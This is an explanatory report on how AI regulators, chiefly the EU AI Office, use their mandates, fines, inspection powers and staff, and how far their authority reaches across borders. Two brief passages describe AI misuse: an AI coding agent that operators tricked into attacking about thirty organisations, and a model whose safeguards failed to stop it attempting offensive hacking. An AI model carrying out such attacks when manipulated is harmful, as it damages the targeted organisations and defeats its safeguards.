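# What AI regulators can enforce, and how far they reach across borders

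## Mandate, capacity and reach: the basic ideas

AI regulators are public bodies that supervise how companies develop, sell and transfer artificial intelligence. Some police the products on a market, while others license exports or protect personal data. A law gives each regulator its mandate, which sets out its tasks and powers and limits whom it may question, what it may order and where it may act. What a regulator achieves also depends on its enforcement capacity (the staff, skills, money and information it has for using those powers) and on how far its authority reaches when the company, the chips or the model are in another country.

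The European Union wrote a law specifically for AI, the AI Act of 2024. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate those models, restrict access to them and fine the companies behind them, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The United States has relied on an export-control statute from 2018. Much of the AI that worries officials in both Brussels and Washington comes from, or goes to, places where they cannot send an inspector.

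### Why a regulator may do only what its statute allows

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes regulatory agencies as bodies that oversee the implementation of rules, promote compliance and in some cases write secondary rules of their own. A legislature decides what an agency regulates, and courts can strike down actions that fall outside that mandate.

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *National Federation of Independent Business et al. v. Department of Labor* (2022) shows how a mandate limits an agency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work, ordered employers with at least 100 staff to have them vaccinated or tested weekly. The Court suspended the rule, which covered about 84 million people. Agencies are "creatures of statute", the majority wrote, and Congress had told this one to deal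 with occupational hazards. Because people could catch the virus nearly everywhere, not only at work, the majority considered the rule a public health measure that the agency had no authority to adopt. The ruling was a preliminary one, on whether the challengers were likely to win, and three justices dissented because they found no such limit in the statute. The limits of a mandate are therefore often open to argument. By the majority's reasoning, though, an agency with power over AI products on sale does not gain power over a company's internal experiments just because the experiments have become more dangerous than the products.

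### What crosses borders

AI proliferation is the spread across borders of advanced AI or of the means to build it. The word comes from nuclear arms control, but uranium is a poor guide to most of what spreads here. Governments have to deal with at least six things, and some are much easier to stop than others:

- Advanced AI chips are physical, costly and rare, so officials can stop many of them at a factory or a port, although the scarcity also makes smuggling pay.
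- Rented computing power lets a customer use chips in somebody else's data centre, so nothing passes through customs and the operator may be the only one who knows who the customer is.
- Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, fit in a file that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and nobody can recall a file after its release to the public.
- Online services are easier to stop, because the company keeps the weights on its own servers and can cut off its users if its government orders it to.
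- Finished AI systems, such as a hiring tool with a model inside, often have a local seller or business customer whom a regulator can hold responsible, though a plain download may have neither.
- The acts of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can touch computers in several countries before any official has heard of them.

Know-how travels as well, mostly with the people who have it.

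The case for controlling state-of-the-art AI chips rests on how few there are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a non-proliferation regime for these chips, puts them at less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. They are also hard to stockpile. But the paper concedes that such a regime gives states and companies a reason to smuggle chips, find training methods that need less computing power, and build their own supply chains.

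The precedent for controlling a model's weights (its trained parameters) is less encouraging. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) see the same problem returning with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

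American export law has moved through this list in stages. Woodward and Rogoyski date the start to October 2022, when the US tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) if training used more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched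 the models off for everyone.

The department probably did not have this power. American rules treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A person who types a question into an online model sees the answer but never the weights or the code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from the Harvard Law Review, makes this its central point and adds that officials had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department would probably reply that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the same rules do not treat sharing the machine-readable form of ordinary software as this kind of export, even though engineers can, with effort,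 reconstruct the original code from it.

The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then it had had a worldwide effect. The letter had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as the Miami Herald reported, and Anthropic, an American company, complied at once, while a different company, Legion Legaltech, went to court. An agency with a doubtful mandate can evidently still secure compliance from a firm within easy reach.

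### Two kinds of jurisdiction

Firms abroad are another matter. International lawyers discuss them under the heading of jurisdiction, and Ryngaert (2014), in *The Concept of Jurisdiction in International Law*, frames the subject as a search for links: what connection, if any, does a state need before it may apply its law to a person or a situation? That depends on which kind of authority the state is using. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to apply rules to certain people and conduct, sometimes abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience by searching premises, seizing goods or collecting fines, and it normally ends at the border. (Lawyers keep a separate category for the authority of courts to hear cases.)

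The classic illustration is a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* ran into a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested that Turkey could not try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship unless it could point to a rule of international law that allowed it.

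The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, which decided for Turkey in 1927 on the president's casting vote. The judges held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. France had treated this limit as also covering what a state does at home, but the judges held that a state has wide discretion within its own territory to apply its laws and courts to events elsewhere. France had found no rule against doing so in a case like this one.

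Lawyers now allow states less freedom than that. A state needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it wants to regulate, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*. Later treaties also reversed the result for collisions at sea. But the distinction between the two kinds of authority still holds. Turkish law could have covered Demons wherever he went, but the Turkish police could arrest him only because his ship stopped at Constantinople.

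The Court's reasoning about where the offence took place matters especially for trade. The deaths happened on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory, so Turkey could regard the offence as having taken place there. Competition law took a similar idea much further with the effects doctrine, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Judge Learned Hand (1945), in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America et al*, applied it to a Canadian company that had joined European producers in a cartel run through a Swiss corporation. Their 1936 agreement made members pay royalties on output above a quota. Hand held that such an agreement, even though made abroad, broke American law if the parties meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did. He added that courts should not assume that Congress meant to punish conduct with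 no consequences in the country.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a comparable position in 2017, in a case about computer chips. The Commission had fined Intel over payments and rebates that rewarded computer makers for buying Intel's processors instead of those of its rival AMD. Some of the deals were with Lenovo, a Chinese company, for processors delivered in China, and Intel argued that these were none of Europe's business. The judges disagreed. EU competition law applies if it is foreseeable that conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and probable effects are enough. Nor could Intel have the Lenovo deals judged alone, since they belonged to a wider plan to keep Lenovo notebooks with AMD processors off the market everywhere, Europe included. (Intel won the appeal on a different ground.)

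None of this directly gives an AI regulator power. International law leaves states a lot of room, and the tighter limits usually come from their own law. American courts, for example, presume that a federal statute covers only domestic conduct unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. How far an agency can reach abroad therefore depends first on its mandate.

### The usual links to conduct abroad

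Five links do most of the work in laws that touch AI:

- Sale into the market. Most duties in the EU AI Act begin with placing on the market, the moment when a provider (the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name) first makes it available in the EU. The provider's home address does not matter.
- Effects at home. Competition authorities use this one most. Few countries besides the United States treat it as a legal basis of its own, according to *Extraterritoriality under competition law*; elsewhere lawyers tend to count it as a kind of territorial connection.
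- The origin of the goods. American export rules follow American items after they have left the country, and this is why the letter to Anthropic mentioned re-exports, which are onward transfers from one foreign country to another.
- The nationality of the firm. A state may regulate its own companies abroad, as the United States does when it forbids them to bribe foreign officials.
- Use of the output. The AI Act also covers a provider outside the EU if organisations inside it use what the provider's system produces, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explained for readers of the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

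These links overlap. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in a third country and sells access to it in Europe. China, the United States, the third country and the EU could each have a claim to regulate some part of that business, and customary international law has no rule for deciding whose claim comes first.

### Four types of body

The bodies that deal with AI across borders differ in what they can make a company do.

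| Type of body | Example | Legal basis | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market regulator | EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Fines on providers of general-purpose models |
| Export-control agency | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Licence requirements |
| Data-protection authority | France's CNIL | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Orders to stop using personal data, with fines behind them |
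| Testing institute | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government decision; no statutory power to compel companies | Test results |

Unlike the other bodies, the testing institutes do not regulate anyone. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking operations. They published that finding but had no power to make Moonshot change the model.

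### Four questions for every case

How much any of these bodies can do about a particular risk depends on whether its mandate covers the risk, whether it can detect the risk, whether it has the staff to act, and whether it can enforce its orders.

Whether a law covers an AI model can depend on a few words of the statute. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the AI Act may cover some models that never reach the public, although a law triggered by a sale may seem to exclude a model that a company keeps for its own use. Until a regulator or a court settles such a question, companies and officials can each read the text in their own favour.

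Regulators also need to find out what has happened, and they will often depend on companies to tell them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, which it later made public. Operators whom it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Regulators can also demand documents or answers from companies, but they have to know roughly what to ask for. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* recounts that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

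Staffing tends to lag behind legislation. The AI Act leaves much of the supervision of high-risk AI systems to national authorities, and each EU country was supposed to have a single point of contact for them by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had reportedly notified the Commission of one. Companies may have the same legal duties across the EU, but the chance that anybody checks them varies a great deal between countries.

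Jurisdiction to enforce matters again when a regulator tries to make a foreign company comply with an order. A regulator can write to a company on another continent, find that it broke the law and announce a fine. To collect the money, though, it needs either the help of a foreign government or something within its own territory that it can act against, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or sales that the company does not want to lose. Some laws try to solve this problem by requiring foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the jurisdiction who answers to the regulator, but a company with no local business may ignore this requirement.

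## The EU AI Office: its powers and its staff

Only the European Commission may enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and it does so through the AI Office. The Office has no separate legal existence, because the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, as Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The Office's staff investigate, but the Commission itself would decide whether to fine an American AI company. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and this can conflict with its enforcement role. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

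The Act has two layers of rules for models, according to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. These duties are lighter for free, open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the Act, systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computational operations, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

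These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them. Providers of models on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so for now the Office can act mainly on newer models.

Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that offers one way to meet the duties. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Office focuses on whether signatories keep to the code. Other companies can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

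### How a case begins

The Office monitors providers continuously. "Technical compliance dialogues" are its first tool of choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient. The dialogues had been running for a year by August 2026. Christoph warns that if they produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them.

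Firms that build products on another company's model also have a right to complain to the Office about the model's provider, and on 31 July 2026 the European Commission published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) for them. These firms know the model better than most people outside the company that made it. But they have to identify themselves to the Office, and a firm whose own product depends on the model may hesitate to report its supplier, even in confidence.

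Members of the public have no equivalent way to complain about AI models. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it covers only complaints about certain finished AI systems and expressly excludes the rules for models. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person could instead complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks AI products already on sale, and that authority could ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. The institute adds that this reading of the Act still needs confirmation in practice.

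People inside the industry have had a whistleblower channel to the Office since the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it, according to Pingen's (2026) *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, and a secure inbox lets the Office ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Legal protection against retaliation applied only from August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, so for the first eight months whistleblowers had only anonymity to protect them. The channel may matter more than the complaints procedures, since much of what the Office needs to know happens inside a few companies.

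The remaining route is the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission selects. If a simple majority of its members agree, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

### Information and access

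The first formal power is the information request. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider or its authorised representative must answer, even though the Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", as Mätzler recounts. A company may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for their mistakes.

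The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate the model itself on two grounds. The Office can do so to check compliance, but only after finding that the information it requested was insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel, without having requested information first. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which consists of one representative from each member state.

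The Act mentions access "through APIs" (the interfaces by which other programs use a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", wording that companies could have disputed at length. Two weeks before its powers began, the European Commission clarified most of this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's evaluators may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. They may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which could otherwise let the company work out what the Office was looking for.

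The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the model's provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection proves sound. These precautions are sensible, but the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as smaller than the Office's own small unit.

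### Orders, commitments and withdrawal from the market

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider take measures to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". At least one lawyer has argued that the Office cannot restrict a model, but the text of the Act contradicts this.

The doubt may come from the word "request". The Office cannot itself turn off a model that runs on a company's servers, perhaps in another country. It tells the provider to act, and a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to do so can be fined. For a company that wants to keep selling in Europe, the request amounts to an order. The request covers only the EU market, so the company could keep offering the model elsewhere, and the Act has no separate rules on exports.

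Oddly, the Office does not seem to need a completed evaluation before it takes a model off the market. The Commission may demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on the much harsher measures of restriction, withdrawal and recall contains no such condition. All these measures must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably expect strong evidence that a recall met that test.

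Most cases will probably end earlier. The Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it requests any measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding that they broke the law. The procedure avoids years of litigation, and the Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its promises. But it also leaves the legal question open, which will matter as long as nobody has tested how the Act's terms apply to real models.

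The July regulation allows the Commission to act faster in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available. It needs only a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act. A provider might well challenge such an order. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act, one about the arrangements for evaluations and the other about procedure in cases that may lead to a fine, and neither mentions interim bans. If the EU courts agreed with the provider, the Office would have to use Article 93 instead.

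### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling for fines on model providers: 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers four kinds of conduct:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act,
- ignoring an information request or answering it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information,
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93,
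- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures come from Article 99(5), which sets the fine for giving incorrect or misleading information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products, as a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. The mistake matters because a company with something to hide would compare the fine for refusing to answer with the fine for the underlying offence. The ceiling is the same for both, so refusing would not lower the company's maximum fine.

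For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Under the supposed lower tier, the cap for withholding information would have been €200 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the fixed cap of €15 million applies, which is 15% of turnover. The two caps are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that point, smaller companies face a maximum fine that is a larger share of their turnover than the 3% larger companies face. However, the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company has made, including those in the code of practice.

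A 3% ceiling on fines is moderate by the standards of EU digital law. Christoph notes that the ceiling is 4% under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Providers have fairly strong rights of defence, which make a quick fine unlikely. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The company can see every document that the findings cite, with other firms' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file if they promise not to show it to their client. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

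The Commission has five years from the end of the offence to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to start collecting it, and it can restart that period too. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests how it may proceed. The duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023 and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph.

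### What the Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, expanded the Office's remit a few days before these powers took effect. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) and gave the Office exclusive responsibility for two groups of finished AI systems, which the European Commission's *Article 75* defines. It also postponed some duties, which received most of the news coverage.

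The first group covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. The second covers systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT belongs to both groups because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models behind it, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Some systems in the first group remain under other authorities. These include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as certain systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide.

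The new remit brings much routine work. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups will report serious incidents to the Office instead of a national authority. The Office also becomes responsible for the checks that some of these systems need before they go on sale, although it must have specialised certification bodies carry them out at the provider's expense. When a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the law, the Office has four months to tell the authority whether it will act and, if not, why.

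Much of this will come later, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until then, the Office can enforce the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and the Act's bans. Since 2 December 2026, these have included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Fines for banned practices have a much higher ceiling, at 7% of turnover or €35 million.

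The Office also gained the power to search a company's offices when it investigates finished systems, which Articles 91 to 93 do not let it do for models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the new provision, which allows officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may ask whether the search is arbitrary or excessive but not whether it is needed.

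The Office can search only premises "located in the Union", so it could search a developer's offices in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco. The power may still be useful against model developers, since most of the large ones also sell a chatbot built on their own model. The Office could enter their European offices as supervisor of the chatbot, and it may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, which would seem to include a case about the underlying model.

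A company that misleads the Office about its chatbot risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million under Article 99(5) of the AI Act. The maximum rises to 3% or €15 million if the company misleads the Office about the model inside the chatbot.

### What is left to the member states

National authorities supervise the remaining AI systems, including most of the high-risk ones that banks, hospitals and employers buy from smaller suppliers. Marcelin explains that each member state must appoint at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and oversees the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems afterwards and can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. One market surveillance authority in each country is also the single point of contact for the others and for Brussels.

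Only eight countries had notified a contact point by March 2026, though some of the other 19 may have appointed authorities without yet reporting them. Under the Omnibus, a national authority that wants the Office to look into a company's chatbot must now send its request through the contact point. An authority in a country without one has no official way to make that request.

The postponement of the high-risk rules has given governments more time. At a meeting of the AI Board on 18 November 2026, they were still exchanging information on market surveillance and banned practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Omnibus moves supervision of the largest companies' systems to Brussels, so enforcement depends less on how quickly national governments act and more on the size of the Office.

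### How many people the Office has

Published counts of the Office's staff in the summer of 2026 ranged from 36 to 145. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament staff figures in a written answer, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave the lowest count, 36, on 28 July. Two days later, a Commission official gave Soares a breakdown by team, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure for the two enforcement units. The New York Times, which Uuk cites, returned to the subject in late September.

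| Date (2026) | Whole Office | AI safety unit | Regulation and compliance unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | more than 140 | more than 40 | not given | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July | not given | 36 | not given | The Next Web |
| 30 July | 145 | 38 | 34 | Soares |
| End of July | not given | 71 together with compliance | 71 together with safety | Politis |
| Late September | not given | about 40 | not given | Uuk |

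The figures hardly conflict once they are sorted this way. The 36 people are the AI safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models. The small differences between 36, 38 and "more than 40" could come from arrivals and departures or from different ways of counting. Together, the safety and compliance units had 71 or 72 people enforcing the Act, about half of the Office. The other half does different work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good".

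On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 people "who will begin monitoring AI companies" (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Soares found that the Commission had only proposed the 38 extra posts, which still depended on the EU budget for 2027. They are almost certainly the same as the "approximately 40" positions that Politis expected during 2027. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of that year.

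That may still be too few. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office wanted another 53 people to take on the work the Omnibus would bring and to run a testing scheme for companies. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. Christoph, who cites this figure, does not explain how Pour Demain reached it, so it is better to treat it as an informed opinion than as a measurement of the workload. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for at least 200 staff in the safety and compliance units combined. Both figures are far above what the Commission has proposed.

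### Why it is hard to hire them

More money would only partly help the Office recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, describes a recruitment process that takes several months, during which candidates accept other jobs. The Office advertised very lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. That would be good pay in most European professions, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens and willing to move to Brussels, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

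The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire faster. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Its initial funding was £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two of the Office's staff left for London in 2025. Because the institute has no law to enforce, it can put its staff on research, while the Office also needs people for procedure, correspondence with companies and eventually litigation.

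The Office has had some success in recruiting. Transformer reports that the safety unit's early members include a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, a former Google employee and a specialist from the British institute.

In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission saying that the Office's resources did not appear to match its tasks. The Commission says the Office is ready and has set up the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. The Commission can also hire outside evaluators, and in cases about finished systems it can make a company that broke the rules repay the full cost of the investigation.

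Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and about 40 specialists can follow them closely if they leave most other providers alone. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has urged the Office to do roughly that. Checking what those companies report is more demanding. In an open letter in November 2026, Pour Demain and other organisations argued that the Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests.

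## European AI sold abroad: the exports the AI Act leaves alone

The AI Office's powers all depend on a link to the EU market. A company that develops AI in the Netherlands and sells it only to customers outside Europe has no such link. Regulators often cannot enforce their rules against foreign companies. The EU could easily enforce rules against this company, because its offices and bank accounts are within reach of European officials, but it has hardly any that apply here.

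### Whom Article 2(1) covers

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists who the Act applies to. The first group is providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU, wherever they are based.

The Act also covers some systems that nobody sells or runs in Europe. A European bank might send its applicants' data to a firm abroad, which runs them through a high-risk system and returns only the results. To stop companies from avoiding the Act in this way, Article 2(1) covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system) if the output "is used in the Union". According to *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), this goes well beyond the GDPR, which applies to companies abroad only if they offer something to people in the EU or monitor them. The paper also notes that an explanatory recital mentions only output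 "intended to be used" in the EU. Because the article is binding and the recital is not, a foreign provider probably has duties under the Act even if its customer forwards results to a European branch without telling it.

The AI Act treats exports differently. Suppose a Dutch company develops software that infers emotions from faces, and a police force outside the EU buys it to look for discontent among its own officers. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so no police force in the EU could buy the software for this purpose. (The Act allows such software for questioning suspects, but classes it as high-risk, which brings strict duties.) The table compares the sale with the main points of Article 2(1).

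| Point | Whom it covers | The Dutch company's sale |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers that supply AI systems or models in the EU | The company is a provider, but it supplies this customer abroad |
| (b) | Deployers in the EU | The deployer is the foreign police force |
| (c) | Providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses the output in the EU | The company is inside the EU and the police use the output at home |
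| (d) | Importers and distributors | Nobody brings the system into the EU or resells it there |
| (e) | Manufacturers that supply AI together with their own product | The company sells only software, and sells it abroad |

The remaining points, on authorised representatives of foreign providers and on affected people in the EU, do not cover the sale either. The AI Act therefore neither prohibits the sale nor requires the company to report it.

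If the company also sold the software to an employer in Belgium, the Act would ban that sale but still not apply to the one outside the EU. If the police force shared its results with a European agency, point (c) could apply to the force, unless it was cooperating under an international agreement with adequate safeguards. Read literally, point (c) would still not cover the Dutch company, because it applies only to providers outside the EU. A court might hesitate to accept that reading, because it treats a European provider more leniently than a foreign one.

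### Systemic risk and harm outside Europe

The Act's focus on Europe also limits what the AI Office must look for in models on the EU market. Under Article 3, a risk counts as systemic only if it has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must assess and reduce such risks "at Union level", and the Office's power to evaluate models for systemic risk has the same limit.

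Limiting the definition of systemic risk to effects on the EU market makes little difference to the worst dangers. If someone used a model to engineer a virus, the epidemic would reach Europe too. The limit matters more when harm stays in one region outside the EU. For example, a government in Asia might use a model to identify anonymous dissidents by their writing style, and millions of people could suffer without any noticeable effect on the EU market. The provider would then have no duty to treat this as a systemic risk, and the AI Office would have no duty to investigate it.

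The Office could treat abuse abroad as evidence of a risk in Europe, because a model that can unmask dissidents in Asia can also unmask them in Europe. But it would have to make that argument each time, and it has no mandate to protect the people already affected abroad. If a European developer offered a model only outside the EU and did not build it into products for the European market, the duties would probably not apply at all, however much computing power the training used.

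### The export clause that Parliament lost

The Commission's original proposal had no rule on exports. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an amendment extending the Act to providers and distributors in the EU that supply banned AI systems outside it. Parliament argued in an accompanying recital that systems the EU finds unacceptable should "equally be deemed to be unacceptable outside the Union", and that it was therefore right to prohibit their export.

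The clause covered only banned systems, so a company could still have exported a high-risk system that met none of the European requirements. But Parliament also wanted a longer list of bans, including emotion recognition by police and border guards. Under its version, the Dutch company could not have sold its software to a foreign police force for use in questioning suspects either. The amendment was clumsily drafted, since it applied the phrase "placing on the market" to sales outside the EU, while the Act defines the phrase as covering only the EU market. Still, the recital left little doubt about what Parliament meant, and the lawyers could have fixed the wording.

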